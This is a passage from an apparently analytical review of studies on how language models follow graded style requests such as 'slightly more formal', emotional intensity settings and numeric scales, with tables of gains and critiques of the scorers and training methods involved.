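The improvement slows quickly, though. Each doubling of N lowered the median error by at most 0.031, so even 128 versions can't have brought it below about 0.25. The comparison with GPT-4.1 is also unequal, because only the smaller model had several attempts and a program that was given the target. A user who wants a slightly more formal email usually has no such program and would have to read all the versions. Software that can measure an attribute could also send the score back to the model and prompt another attempt.

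### Training a model on the score

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B with *reinforcement learning*, which adjusts a model so that replies with a high reward become more likely. For each request, the model wrote 64 versions, and training used the eight best and the eight worst. The reward was higher when the steering error was lower. To keep the problem simple, they measured only reading difficulty and formality and asked for a change in one of them at a time. They then tested the model on 1,024 requests about 64 new texts. The table shows average scores:

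| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
| Untrained, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained on miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained on side effects only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |
| Trained on steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

Training on the full steering error cut the average error by 60%, and the trained model did better with one attempt than the original model did with 128. Training on only one part of the error made the other part worse. For instance, training a model only to avoid side effects does not teach it to make the requested change.

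Side effects rose slightly after training on the full error, from 0.147 to 0.160. The paper's text gives the second figure as 0.121, but that is for the best of 128 versions. The rise is probably misleading, because the original model sometimes copied the text unchanged, which caused no side effects, and the trained model never did. If each copy counts as 0, the original model's real rewrites averaged about 0.169, compared with 0.160 for the trained model. Training thus led to larger edits with about the same side effects.

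Chang and colleagues also report that training made the model better at changing the two attributes independently. When prompts asked for changes to both, the difference in side effects between the easier and the harder combinations almost disappeared:

| Request | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 0.216 | 0.322 |
| Opposite directions | 0.330 | 0.317 |

But the scores became equal mainly because the model got worse at the easy requests, while hardly improving on the harder ones. The trained model does treat the two kinds of request more alike, but that doesn't mean it handles opposite changes well.

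The trained model did far better on the Reddit post, which the researchers picked because it showed the largest improvement. Its rewrite began, "The events of last night occurred after midnight." It raised formality by 0.44, within the requested range, and shortened the sentences from 22.5 to 12.5 words. But the reading grade fell only from 6.0 to 5.8, and the request called for 4 or lower.

### What readers would call formal

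All these results depend on the formulas, whose scores can differ from a reader's judgment. "Massive pizza party at the beach" gets the maximum formality score of 100 because it consists entirely of nouns, an adjective, a preposition and an article. "We regret that we cannot accept your offer" scores below 30 because it has many pronouns and verbs. Slang and contractions don't in themselves affect the score. Both example sentences are invented, and the formula works better on longer texts.

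A model trained with such a formula may learn its quirks. The trained model's version of the talent-show article begins, "So like Natalia Kills is just totally getting roasted on Twitter right now". Adverbs rose from 4.3% to 14.2% of the words and interjections from almost none to over 7%. Most readers would agree that the text is much more informal, but it reads more like a parody than a useful rewrite.

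The side effect measured in that example is also doubtful. The reading grade rose from 9.9 to 12.6 because the filler made the sentences ten words longer, even though the words became shorter. Few readers would find the gossipy version almost three school years harder than the original. As noted earlier, Cachola and colleagues found that this reading formula matches human judgments poorly.

Chang and colleagues partly checked their formulas by asking Llama 3.1 8B whether the source or the rewrite had more of each attribute. Its answers matched the formulas in 84% of comparisons for length, 73% for formality and reading difficulty, and 67% for word variety, compared with 50% for guessing. This is weak support for the formulas, because Llama disagreed with a word count in about one comparison out of six, which makes it a not very reliable judge, and no human readers rated the texts.

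The researchers defend their fixed formulas on the grounds that they keep a judge's mistakes out of the results and that others can replace them with better ones. The first point is sound for length, where the formula measures exactly what the user asked for. For formality, the formula replaces a judge's errors with its own, though its errors are at least the same every time. The objection is more serious for small changes than for large ones, because a shift of five formality points could come from a few pronouns that no reader would notice.

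Some evidence for poor control doesn't depend on formulas. In *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (2025), Vafa, Bentley and colleagues ran user studies with image generators and language models. All the models could produce high-quality results but gave people poor control over the output. This makes it less likely that the formulas explain the whole problem, but it doesn't show that models follow "slightly more formal" in particular poorly.

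Repeating the study on current models would be fairly easy. MLD3's *Measuring the steerability of large language models* provides the study's code, including a sample run on a very small model that takes about 30 minutes. It names no 2026 model among those already tried. A repeat would be more informative about degree words if it kept the sign of each error and asked for "slightly more formal", "more formal" and "much more formal" versions of the same text. The published averages mix all three kinds of request, so they don't show how far apart the versions would be.

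## Requested emotional intensity that comes out too weak

The error figures for text rewriting have no sign, so they don't show whether a model changed a text too little or too much. In a September 2026 experiment on emotional tone that did measure direction, Kim and Khalid asked a version of Llama 3.1 8B for many degrees of feeling between two extremes. The tone of its replies shifted about a quarter as much as requested, or less. This is good evidence of undershoot in one small, specially trained model. How far the result applies to ordinary chat models is much less certain, partly because an automatic scorer made all the measurements.

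### From the least to the most pleasant reply

Psychologists often rate a feeling on *valence* (how pleasant it is) and *arousal* (how activated it is). Contentment has high valence and low arousal, fury is the reverse, and sadness is low on both. Kim and Khalid put both on a scale from −1 to +1 and wrote the target values as a numerical tag before the prompt.

The main test used a fixed set of prompts, with either the requested valence or the requested arousal held at 0 while the other varied from −1 to +1. A trained scorer then estimated the valence and arousal of each reply. The gain was 0.26 for valence and only 0.13 for arousal. Replies to a request for valence +1 scored only about 0.19. For valence requests of 0.9 or more in either direction, the average error was 0.75.

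The scores matched the requested order much better than the requested intensity, with a correlation of 0.94 for valence and a rank correlation of 0.84. The paper doesn't make clear whether these figures are for single replies. If they are, replies to two valence requests half a point apart would score in the right order roughly 80% to 93% of the time, and a user could get about five recognisable degrees of pleasantness, all of them mild.

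### Why correlation and average distance miss it

A correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so it would be a perfect 1 even if every reply scored exactly a tenth of the requested valence. Kim and Khalid say this is why earlier evaluations overlooked the problem.

Some evaluations do not measure intensity. In *AI with Emotions*, Ishikawa and Yoshino (2025) gave nine chat models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, 12 emotional targets specified as numerical values for valence and arousal. All the targets were at full strength, and replies were scored only on whether they pointed in the right emotional direction. A slightly gloomy answer and a despairing one could therefore get the same score. Their conclusion that the models can express specified emotions is reasonable, but the test would not have detected replies that were weaker than requested.

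An average distance can also look small because most of the targets are mild. *VA-DPO* (Kim, 2026), a companion paper that describes the training method, reports a mean distance of 0.092 between the target and the reply, far below the error of 0.75 in the sweep. The targets came from human ratings of ordinary sentences, most of them close to neutral, so a model could stay mild and still be close to most targets.

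The prompts in that test also appear to be the same sentences that supplied the targets. For instance, the headline "Outdated baby food found on shelves" came with a valence target of −0.56. Most people would reply to it with some disgust, so a reply could come close to the target even if the model ignored the tag. The sweep avoids this problem because it pairs every prompt with every target.

### How the model learned to follow the tag

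Kim and Khalid's abstract describes undershoot as a general property of instruction-tuned models, but the 0.26 belongs to a model that they had trained to follow these tags. The training used *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a method that teaches a model from pairs of better and worse replies. It had four steps:

1. The original Llama model wrote several replies to each prompt and target.
2. The scorer estimated the valence v and arousal a of each reply, and a program computed the distance to the target (v*, a*), which is d = √((v − v*)² + (a − a*)²).
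3. The program paired up the replies and kept only pairs whose distances differed by more than 0.2. The closer reply was the winner, w, and the other was the loser, l.
4. Training made the winners more likely relative to the losers.

For each pair, the fourth step reduces this quantity:

loss = −log σ( β · [ log(π(w) / π₀(w)) − log(π(l) / π₀(l)) ] )

Here π is the probability of a reply under the model being trained, π₀ is its probability under the original model, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the original. The distance d only determines which reply wins and doesn't appear in the formula, so a reply that narrowly beats a dull alternative counts as much as one that hits the target.

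Neither paper gives a gain for the original model, but Kim tested it with an ordinary instruction to respond with a given valence and arousal. The correlations on the corpus sentences were 0.80 for valence and 0.46 for arousal, compared with 0.93 and 0.75 after training. The original model was clearly worse at following the targets, but the correlations don't show whether it undershot more, because a model's output can vary widely in intensity and still correlate poorly with the targets if it often misses them.

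### Nothing extreme to prefer

Kim and Khalid trace the undershoot to the first step. The original model rarely wrote anything extreme, even when the tag specified it. Averaged over all prompts, the most extreme reply in each set of candidates was about 0.22 from neutral for valence and 0.13 for arousal.

An invented example shows why this matters. The target is valence +1 and arousal 0, and the original model writes four replies that all have an arousal of 0:

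| Reply | Valence | Distance to target |
|---|---|---|
| A | −0.05 | 1.05 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| C | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| D | 0.22 | 0.78 |

Only one of the six possible pairs, A and D, differs by more than 0.2, so training makes D more likely than A. D is only slightly pleasant, but the model learns it as the right response to a request for maximum pleasantness. An ecstatic reply would have won every comparison, but none was available. The targets used in training made this worse because they came from a corpus of mostly neutral text and were seldom extreme.

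If this explanation is right, more extreme targets and candidates should steepen the slope. Kim and Khalid first drew the training targets evenly from the whole range. They then also sampled 16 replies per prompt with more randomness, so that unusual replies would turn up more often. The last two columns show the average valence error for requests of 0.9 or more and the mean distance on the corpus sentences:

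| Model and training | Valence gain | Arousal gain | Error at extremes | Distance on corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, corpus targets | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.092 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, even targets | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.69 | 0.111 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, even targets and more varied replies | 0.40 | 0.14 | 0.59 | 0.107 |
| Qwen3 8B, even targets and more varied replies | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.092 |

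The replies became noticeably warmer. To a headline about a Canadian autism breakthrough, the first Llama version replied, "That's a very encouraging development." The version with both changes began, "I'm thrilled to hear about the latest breakthrough". The first reply had a valence score of 0.23 and the second 0.37, both below the target of 0.44.

For valence, the remedy clearly helped Llama, and three training runs gave nearly the same gain (0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.02). The paper reports that the remedy raised the gain by about 54% on both models, but it doesn't give Qwen's gain before the remedy, so readers can't check that improvement.

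For arousal, the remedy failed on Llama. The average gain was almost unchanged at 0.14 and varied widely between runs (standard deviation 0.07). The most extreme arousal in a set of candidates also barely changed, rising from about 0.13 to 0.15. Qwen's candidates reached higher arousal and its gain was also higher, which fits the explanation.

Stronger emotion may also make replies less relevant. Even with the milder corpus targets, a judge model rated the trained model's replies 3.11 out of 5 for relevance, compared with 3.68 for the original model's. Kim and Khalid don't report relevance ratings for the stronger version.

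### Whether the original model can't or doesn't

The evidence for the proposed cause is suggestive. Making the targets even accounts for half of the valence improvement on Llama, from 0.26 to 0.33, without any increase in randomness or in the number of replies. But the experiment changed all three together, and Kim and Khalid acknowledge that they did not separate the effects.

They also argue that the format of the request doesn't explain the weak output, because the gain was no better when they replaced the written tag with learned numerical inputs. But both versions describe the emotion by two coordinates, and they didn't test a request in ordinary words, such as "reply with overwhelming joy". The original model had no training on the tag when it wrote its candidates, so "v*=1.0" may not have been a clear instruction. The missing extremes could then reflect an unclear request more than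 a tendency to avoid emotional text.

*GPT's Devastated and LLaMA's Content* (Choudhury, Kumar and Martin, 2025) offers some support for this doubt. In the study, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B wrote sentences that express 18 emotions. The prompt described each emotion by its name, by an emoji, by verbal levels such as "very high valence", or by numbers from −5 to +5. Human readers then rated how well each sentence conveyed the emotion. Numbers worked significantly worse than names for GPT-4 Turbo, and significantly worse than verbal levels for Llama. But the readers saw the emotion in the same format as the model, so part of the difference may come from people struggling with the numbers.

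The combinations in the sweep may also have made extreme replies harder to produce. When the requested valence was +1, the requested arousal stayed at 0, which describes a supremely pleasant reply with no more than average excitement. Such a reply is hard to imagine because very pleasant and very unpleasant texts both tend to be arousing. A request for an "extremely happy" message doesn't limit excitement in this way, so the model might go further for that request than for the tag.

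### How much the scorer flattens the slope

These figures all depend on a scorer that Kim trained on EmoBank, a collection of about 10,000 English sentences with human ratings from 1 to 5. Most of the sentences are rated close to neutral, so when the scorer's predictions are uncertain and default to the average, they move towards neutral.

Its published agreement with human ratings gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose the scorer minimises the squared error as well as its information allows. The slope b of its scores against human ratings then equals the variance of the scores divided by the variance of the ratings, and the agreement index c equals 2b / (1 + b). This rearranges to

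b = c / (2 − c)

The index was 0.79 for valence and 0.55 for arousal, so the slope b would be about 0.65 for valence and 0.38 for arousal. Dividing the measured gains by these slopes gives 0.40 for valence and 0.34 for arousal. These aren't proper corrections, because noise in the human ratings causes some of the flattening and the scorer may behave differently on extreme texts. On this estimate, the scorer could explain most of the gap between valence and arousal, but models would still fall well short of the requested intensity on both.

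The ends of the scale are also hard to reach. Kim converted the ratings with (x − 3) / 2, so a sentence has a valence of +1 only if its human rating is 5. The sentences that Kim and Khalid present as strongly emotional have targets of only −0.56, +0.50 and +0.44. A model with a gain of 1 would have to write replies far more extreme than these, and even a skilled human writer might not achieve that gain.

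Kim and Khalid checked their result with a second scorer of a different design and report the same undershoot. But they trained it on the same corpus, so it probably has the same bias towards neutral scores. Kim also tested both scorers on tweets, where their valence scores separated positive from negative emotions almost perfectly. That test doesn't show whether the scores are too close to neutral, because a scorer that gave every happy tweet +0.1 and every angry one −0.1 would also pass.

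The scorer affects both the finding that the replies are too weak and the explanation for it, because Kim and Khalid also used it to show that the candidates were close to neutral. If it scores extreme texts as too mild, both the candidates and the final replies would look milder than they are, and their scores would still rise and fall together.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, pushed the same Llama model towards pleasant or unpleasant text by changing its internal activations while it wrote. They used a different scorer, but it was also trained on EmoBank. At the greatest strength, the average valence rose by 0.75 or fell by 0.73 on the scale from 1 to 5, which puts the texts at about +0.40 and −0.34 on Kim and Khalid's scale. In the sweep, the remedied model's replies reached about +0.38 for a request of +1. Both methods ended up close to +0.4, and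 the limit may lie in the model or in scorers trained on EmoBank. One way to find out would be to score human-written texts that readers find ecstatic or furious and see how high or low the scores go.

### Chat models that get the request in words

*Don't Get Too Excited* (Fazzi, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence about ordinary chat models. The researchers tested 12 open models with up to 27 billion parameters, without extra training. The prompt assigned the model a character, such as a 17-year-old Spanish girl called Ana, and described the character's mood with one of five valence phrases, from "very negative (unpleasant)" to "very positive (pleasant)", and one of five arousal phrases, from "very calm" to "very excited". The model then answered five scripted lines from a neutral partner, and the researchers repeated this 50 times per model.

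These are the rank correlations between the requested and the scored mood for four of the better models and one of the worst:

| Model | Valence | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.78 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.72 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Orca 2 7B | 0.15 | −0.14 |

Across the models, the replies tended to be more pleasant and less aroused than requested. In a second experiment with the four best models, requests for negative moods often produced text that was more than two points too pleasant. If a point is one step on the prompts' five-step scale, a character meant to be "very negative" would come out neutral or better. When the prompts requested high arousal, the replies fell short by up to one point. Very positive characters were also less positive than requested, but the shift towards neutral was much larger for negative characters.

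Kim and Khalid describe the study by Fazzi and colleagues as a qualitative observation, which understates it. The study measured the offsets, though it didn't report a slope. Its results also lean towards the positive, which Kim and Khalid's trained model doesn't seem to do. A straight line for that model, with a slope of 0.26 and a value of 0.19 at a request of +1, would reach about −0.33 at −1, slightly further from neutral on the unpleasant side.

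In the second experiment, two characters with different moods talked to each other for 20 rounds. When one was very happy and the other very unhappy, the gap in valence shrank from 2.0 points to 0.2 for Llama 3 and from 2.2 to 0.2 for Gemma 2, but only from 1.9 to 1.4 for Mistral. In one conversation, the unhappy character opened with "Another disaster waiting to happen!" and was soon laughing along with the cheerful one. The researchers had written the opening greetings to match the moods, so the early gaps are weaker evidence about the models than the later ones. If a model's first reply is less intense than requested, its later replies may fall further short as its partner's mood affects it.

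The study has two weaknesses that could exaggerate the effect. The prompts called arousal a "level of intensity", so a character could feel a very negative emotion "with a very calm level of intensity". A model could reasonably interpret that as a mild emotion and write something close to neutral. The second weakness is the scorer. Its training on 34 datasets in 13 languages makes it more independent of EmoBank, but its correlation with human ratings was only 0.592 for valence and 0.719 for arousal, so it could also have scored extreme texts as more moderate than they were. Fazzi and colleagues had no human raters either.

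Even so, the finding about negative moods agrees with the personality tests described earlier, in which most models wrote calm texts when asked for high neuroticism. An angry complaint is therefore more likely than a cheerful greeting to come out too weak, at least from models of that generation.

### What human readers have rated

Human ratings show that an automatic scorer can miss a change that readers notice. For Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, 190 people gave over 7,000 ratings to texts by an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. The researchers set the strength of each emotion by changing the model's activations, in eight steps from none to the strongest. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering, and the classifier figures are approximate:

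| Emotion | Human readers (0 to 7) | Classifier (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 to 4.86 | 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0 |
| Fear | 0.85 to 4.80 | 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0 |
| Joy | 2.57 to 3.83 | 0.1–0.2 to 0.9–1.0 |
| Anger | 0.91 to 3.10 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

Readers saw a clear rise in anger, but the classifier's anger score barely changed, and much of the increase showed up as disgust instead. Its joy score, by contrast, rose almost to the maximum when readers saw only a modest increase. The classifier outputs probabilities for emotion categories, unlike the scorer Kim and Khalid used. Still, its results are a good reason not to assume that a gain of 0.26 or 0.13 matches what a reader would perceive.

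The ratings for fear and disgust also show that a small open model can write text that people find strongly emotional, although the text became harder to understand as the steering got stronger. But nobody asked this model for "slightly" or "extremely" fearful text, so the study doesn't show how much a prompt alone would have changed the emotional intensity.

Human tests of graded emotion go back at least to *Affect-LM* (2017), which varied a strength setting in a much older kind of language model and had raters judge the resulting sentences on seven-point scales. *PROEMO* (2025) ran a similar test on synthetic speech, in which 20 listeners identified low, medium and high emotional intensity with about 72% accuracy (guessing would give 33%). Listeners can use the voice as well as the words, so the result doesn't carry over to written replies.

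For prompted text, the closest human evidence is the ten-level test by Zhou and colleagues, where people's choices supported the ratings of anger and happiness. That test could not detect a limited range of intensity, because the researchers chose the lowest and highest targets after looking at sample texts. Choudhury and colleagues nearly tested degrees of anger, since their list included "annoyed", "angry" and "furious", but they asked how well each sentence conveyed its own label. A sentence can convey "furious" fairly well while sounding only a little angrier than the one for "annoyed".

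As of October 2026, no one seems to have published a test in which this year's leading models write emotional replies at several requested intensities and readers rate how intense the replies are. A useful test would ask models for slightly, fairly and extremely angry replies to the same complaints, mix in replies that people wrote to the same instructions, and have readers rate them all on one scale. The ratings of the human replies would show how much anger "extremely" normally calls for, so the experimenter wouldn't have to assume that it means the top of the scale.

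## Numbers in place of words, such as "formality 2 out of 7"

People disagree about how much "slightly" means, so a prompt can use a number instead, such as "formality 2 out of 7", which has a definite place on a scale. But the number only helps if the model can match it to the right degree of formality, and the small models tested so far seem to do this poorly. In a 2026 test of Qwen3 8B, an open model from 2025, each extra point requested raised the output by only about a third of a point.

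### Thirty-five attributes on a scale from 1 to 7

*From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* presents a writing tool with sliders and includes a test of numeric instructions. The researchers put an instruction such as "formality: 2/7" before each of 100 writing prompts sampled from real chatbot conversations. They used 30 combinations of attributes (ten with one attribute, ten with two and ten with three) and varied the settings from 1 to 7. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each attribute appeared in the output, also from 1 to 7.

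The average gain was 0.32, so moving a setting from 1 to 7 would raise the rating by about 1.9 points instead of 6. Kim and Khalid measured a similar gain of 0.26 for valence in their sweep, although they had trained their model to follow its numbers. The response was weak across attributes, and hardly any can have been exaggerated, because the gains were on average 0.69 away from 1, which is almost exactly what an average of 0.32 implies if every gain is below 1.

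The paper's appendix repeats the analysis with a second judge model, GPT-5.4, and reports an average gain of 0.31. The gain was 0.45 when the prompt set one attribute, 0.31 for two and 0.26 for three. The single-attribute figure is the best guide to a simple request such as "formality 2 out of 7". Even at that gain, moving the request from 1 to 7 raises the measured intensity by only about 2.7 points.

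### Multiplying the effect of a phrase

The researchers compared these prompts with a method that changes the model's word choices directly. At every step, a language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each word piece). The method calculates these probabilities twice, once with a phrase such as "Be formal" in the prompt and once without it. The difference for a word x is the effect of the phrase:

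F(x) = log p(x | with phrase) − log p(x | without phrase)

The method then multiplies this effect by a number λ and adds it to the probabilities without the phrase:

log p_λ(x) = log p(x | without phrase) + λ · F(x)

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it has the same effect as in an ordinary prompt. Values above 1 exaggerate the effect, and negative values reverse it.

Suppose an email can begin only with "Hi" or "Dear", and adding "Be formal" to the prompt raises the model's probability of picking "Dear" from 20% to 50%. The phrase has quadrupled the odds of "Dear", from 1:4 to 1:1. Each further increase of 1 in λ quadruples them again, so the probability of "Dear" is 80% at λ = 2 and 94% at λ = 3.

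This method had an average gain of 0.61, nearly twice that of the numeric prompts. The appendix gives separate gains for ten of the 35 attributes, five where the method helped a great deal and five where it did worse than the prompt:

| Attribute | Number in the prompt | Multiplied phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable | 0.09 | 0.87 |
| Tense | 0.10 | 0.99 |
| Anger | 0.17 | 0.81 |
| Forgiving | 0.23 | 0.84 |
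| Immoderation | 0.27 | 1.06 |
| Generous | 0.31 | −0.08 |
| Agreeable | 0.32 | 0.04 |
| Friendly | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| Warmth | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Active | 0.51 | 0.48 |

The contrast is most informative for tense, unstable and angry writing, which a numeric prompt hardly changed. When the method amplified the phrase instead, the same model could write across most of the scale, and the same judge recognised the difference. So the low gains for these attributes can't be due only to the model being unable to write tense text or the judge avoiding the ends of the scale.

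Unpleasant emotions have some of the lowest gains, which fits the earlier evidence on chat models. But 4,200 ratings per method works out to only ten prompts for each combination, so most of these slopes probably come from 70 to 140 texts, and differences of 0.1 between attributes may be chance. An attribute that appeared only in a combination of three would also have had a lower gain for that reason alone.

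The method fails on friendly and generous writing, which shows that it isn't simply a stronger version of the prompt. It may fail because Qwen3 is friendly by default, so adding "Be friendly" would change few of its word choices, and λ would mostly multiply small, accidental differences.

The comparison also gave the method an advantage. The researchers spread the seven levels evenly over λ from −10 to 10, so the highest level multiplied the effect of the phrase by ten and the lowest reversed it just as strongly. The judge rated only intensity, so the result doesn't show whether texts at these extremes were still worth reading. No prompt asked for "slightly tense" or "extremely tense" text, so the experiment can't show whether numbers work better or worse than degree words.

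### The slider that users get

Measured intensity stopped rising at a λ of about 3.33, which was level 5 in the test. Levels 5, 6 and 7 must therefore have produced much the same kind of text, another case of collapse. The researchers responded by giving the tool's slider a range from 0 to 3, with seven positions 0.5 apart. All of these fall between levels 4 and 5 of the test, so the gain of 0.61 doesn't describe the slider people use.

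The paper's examples suggest that the shorter range has visible degrees. An announcement of a campus event begins "Join us for Campus Sustainability Day" at λ = 0. At 1 it gains an exclamation mark, and at 3 it begins "Get ready to celebrate, connect, and make a difference". But these are chosen examples, and the paper reports no separate gain for this range.

In a user study, 12 people tried to reproduce target emails and explanations, either with the tool or by chatting with the same model. Their texts met an average of 3.61 of the four target preferences with the tool and 3.31 with chat. The scoring covered only whether a preference such as a formal tone was clearly present, not its degree, and the tool also offered other help, such as switches and menus. People evidently liked graded controls, since about half of the 530 controls they created were sliders, and sliders accounted for roughly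 86% of all adjustments.

Users can't tell from a slider how the software applies its value. According to the paper, writing tools most often put the value into the prompt, as the text editor Textoshop does with a scale from 0 to 10. Such tools depend on how well the model follows numbers. Another system, Steerable Chatbots, changes the model's internal activations along directions that its developers prepared in advance.

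### Whether a judge could tell a 6 from a 7

The human check of the judge was fairly small. Three of the researchers each rated the same 126 texts without knowing where they came from. The judge's agreement with them had a kappa of 0.410, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is usually called moderate. The paper doesn't say whether this version of kappa counts near misses as partial agreement. If near misses don't count, 0.410 is respectable on a seven-point scale, because a rating of 5 instead of 6 is treated as complete disagreement.

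Kappa also can't show whether the judge compresses its ratings, which would make the true gain higher than 0.32. The comparison between the two methods is more reliable than either figure alone, because the same judge rated both. The second judge's nearly identical averages are mildly reassuring, but both judges come from OpenAI and may share a bias.

The paper doesn't report how often neighbouring levels can be told apart, but its confidence intervals allow an estimate. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the standard error of the slope is

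SE = σ / √(n · v)

where σ is the scatter of the ratings around the line, n is the number of ratings and v is the variance of the requested levels. Here n is 4,200, v is 4 and the standard error is about 0.0145, so σ is about 1.9 points. A text requested at 7 would then get a higher rating than one requested at 6 only about 55% of the time.

That estimate is too pessimistic for a single attribute, because the scatter includes differences between attributes. For example, most texts will score higher on friendliness than on anger regardless of the prompt. Suppose the scatter within one attribute is half as large and the prompt sets nothing else, so that the gain is 0.45. The chance that the judge orders neighbouring levels correctly then rises to about 63%, and levels must be about four steps apart to be ordered correctly nine times in ten. A seven-point scale would then have only two reliably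 different levels, such as 1 and 5.

On a scale from 1 to 10, the texts for 6, 7 and 8 would probably be even closer together, because a longer scale would divide the same narrow range into more steps.

### Asking for the score a text should get

A more literal prompt tells the model what score its answer should receive. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) used such prompts as a baseline for their method in *Precise Attribute Intensity Control in Large Language Models via Targeted Representation Editing*. They tested two small open models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4-mini, on general questions and programming tasks.

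For the general questions, the prompt described each point on a scale from 0 ("completely unsatisfactory") to 4 ("excellent"). It defined helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and then asked for an answer that would receive particular scores on all five. A trained scorer rated the answers. The researchers first removed every question where the model's ordinary answer already had the right scores, and then counted how often the new answer matched all five. The distances in the table are the differences from the requested scores, added up over the five attributes:

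| Requested scores | Model | All five matched | Distance, ordinary prompt | Distance, scores in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 5.39% | 2.19 | 2.17 |
| 4, 4, 4, 2, 2 | Phi-4-mini | 5.23% | 2.46 | 2.42 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | Llama 3.2 3B | 2.47% | 2.76 | 2.73 |
| 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 | Phi-4-mini | 5.18% | 2.76 | 2.67 |
| 4, 4, 4, 3, 3 | Llama 3.2 3B | 1.20% | 3.12 | 3.12 |
| 4, 3, 4, 2, 3 | Phi-4-mini | 0.59% | 2.78 | 2.72 |

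On the programming tasks, the share of complete matches ranged from 0.72%, for the uneven set 2, 3, 2, 2, 3, to 9.46%, for a 3 on every attribute. Models missed uneven sets almost every time, although these are the requests for which separate numbers would be useful. The results don't show which of the five scores was wrong, and they don't cover the bottom of the scale, since no target included a 0 or a 1.

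A success rate of 5% understates how often individual scores matched, because an answer succeeded only if all five did. If the attributes were independent, a model that got each one right 55% of the time would match all five in 5% of its answers.

On the other hand, the numbers may have had almost no effect. Any change to a prompt produces a somewhat different answer, and some of the new answers will have the right scores by luck. The study had no control with the wrong scores in the prompt, which would have shown how many. Adding the scores reduced the total error over five attributes by at most 0.10 points, and for one target the error increased slightly, which suggests that luck played a large part.

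Some of the requests also conflicted with the model's training to be as helpful as it can. To earn a 3 for correctness, for example, a model has to write an answer with minor gaps. A request for moderate formality has no such conflict. But Llama also did poorly on complexity and verbosity, which are closer to ordinary matters of style. Its success rate fell from 5.39% to 1.20% when the target for both rose from 2 to 3.

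Zhang and colleagues' method adjusts the model's internal state towards the target as it writes. It matched all five scores in about 2% to 31% of cases, even though its training used the same scorer as the test. Matching five scores exactly is therefore hard for these models even when they don't have to interpret numbers in a prompt.

The researchers also gave the models further attempts, with the previous answer left in the conversation. For one set of lower targets, the number of successful answers from prompting rose from about 28 after the first round to over 50 after the second, then levelled off. Zhang and colleagues attribute the rise to the earlier answers, which they say serve as examples. But the totals are cumulative, so the second round added roughly as many successes as the first. A fresh attempt without examples might have added as many. The template they print for these rounds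 also omits the score the earlier answer received, so the model can hardly learn from that answer what a 3 looks like.

### Numbers compared with words and named levels

Comparing numbers with words requires testing both on the same task. Zhou and colleagues tested only phrases, but two studies described earlier allow a partial comparison. Numbers worked less well than words in the emotion test by Choudhury and colleagues. In the rewriting test by Chang and colleagues, a scale from 1 to 10 was among the prompt changes that mostly helped a little. This evidence doesn't favour numbers in general.

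*Out-of-the-Box Graded Vocabulary Lists with Generative Language Models* (Alfter, 2024) compares a bare numeric scale from 0 to 4 with the levels A1 to C1 of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which language teachers use to describe learners from beginner to advanced. Numbers did better, which seems to favour using them, but the task was to grade the difficulty of existing words, not to write. The comparison covered only one model, Mistral 7B, in two languages. On an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.36 with numbers and 0.20 with CEFR labels for Dutch, and 0.18 and 0.12 for Swedish. With the labels it tended to answer A1, perhaps because that came first in the list.

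Alfter's second experiment asked models to produce words at a numbered level, but it had no version with CEFR labels. He requested 100 words for each level from 0 to 4 in five languages and looked them up in lists based on textbooks. Of the GPT-4o words that appeared in the lists, 487 (25%) were at the requested level and 1,448 were at another. The four smaller models scored between 20% and 26%. A model that ignored the requested level would score about 20%, because its words would be spread across the five levels in the same way for every request.

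These figures understate how well the models followed the scale. A word one level off counted as a complete miss, and the lists define a word's level only roughly, by the first textbook stage where it appears. In English, GPT-4o offered "lion" and "ant" at level 0 and "pernicious" and "vicissitude" at level 4, so it clearly distinguished the two ends of the scale.

But its hardest words were too hard. Level 4 stood for C1, and few textbooks at that level teach "vicissitude". Llama 3 8B chose even harder words, such as "callipygian" at level 3 and "mumpsimus" at level 4. The prompt had described level 4 only as "hardest", which the models apparently interpreted as the hardest words in the language. Qwen3's numeric settings, by contrast, mostly changed the text too little, so whether a model overshoots or undershoots depends partly on how it interprets the ends of the scale.

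Describing the levels may therefore help more than choosing between numbers and labels. *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring* (2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which GPT-4 wrote stories for a requested CEFR level and made fewer errors when the prompts described the framework in more detail. For formality, the equivalent would be to show the model sample emails at 1 and 7 before asking for a 2.

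## Mild requests that produce exaggerated outputs

A mild request can also produce exaggerated output, as when a prompt for a "slightly sarcastic" reply yields a jibe in every sentence. As of October 2026, no one seems to have tested this directly by asking models for "slightly sarcastic" and "sarcastic" texts and comparing them with what people write. The evidence that models overdo mild requests is therefore indirect, and comes from models that judge speakers, play characters or imitate real people.

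### Reading too much into "about $500"

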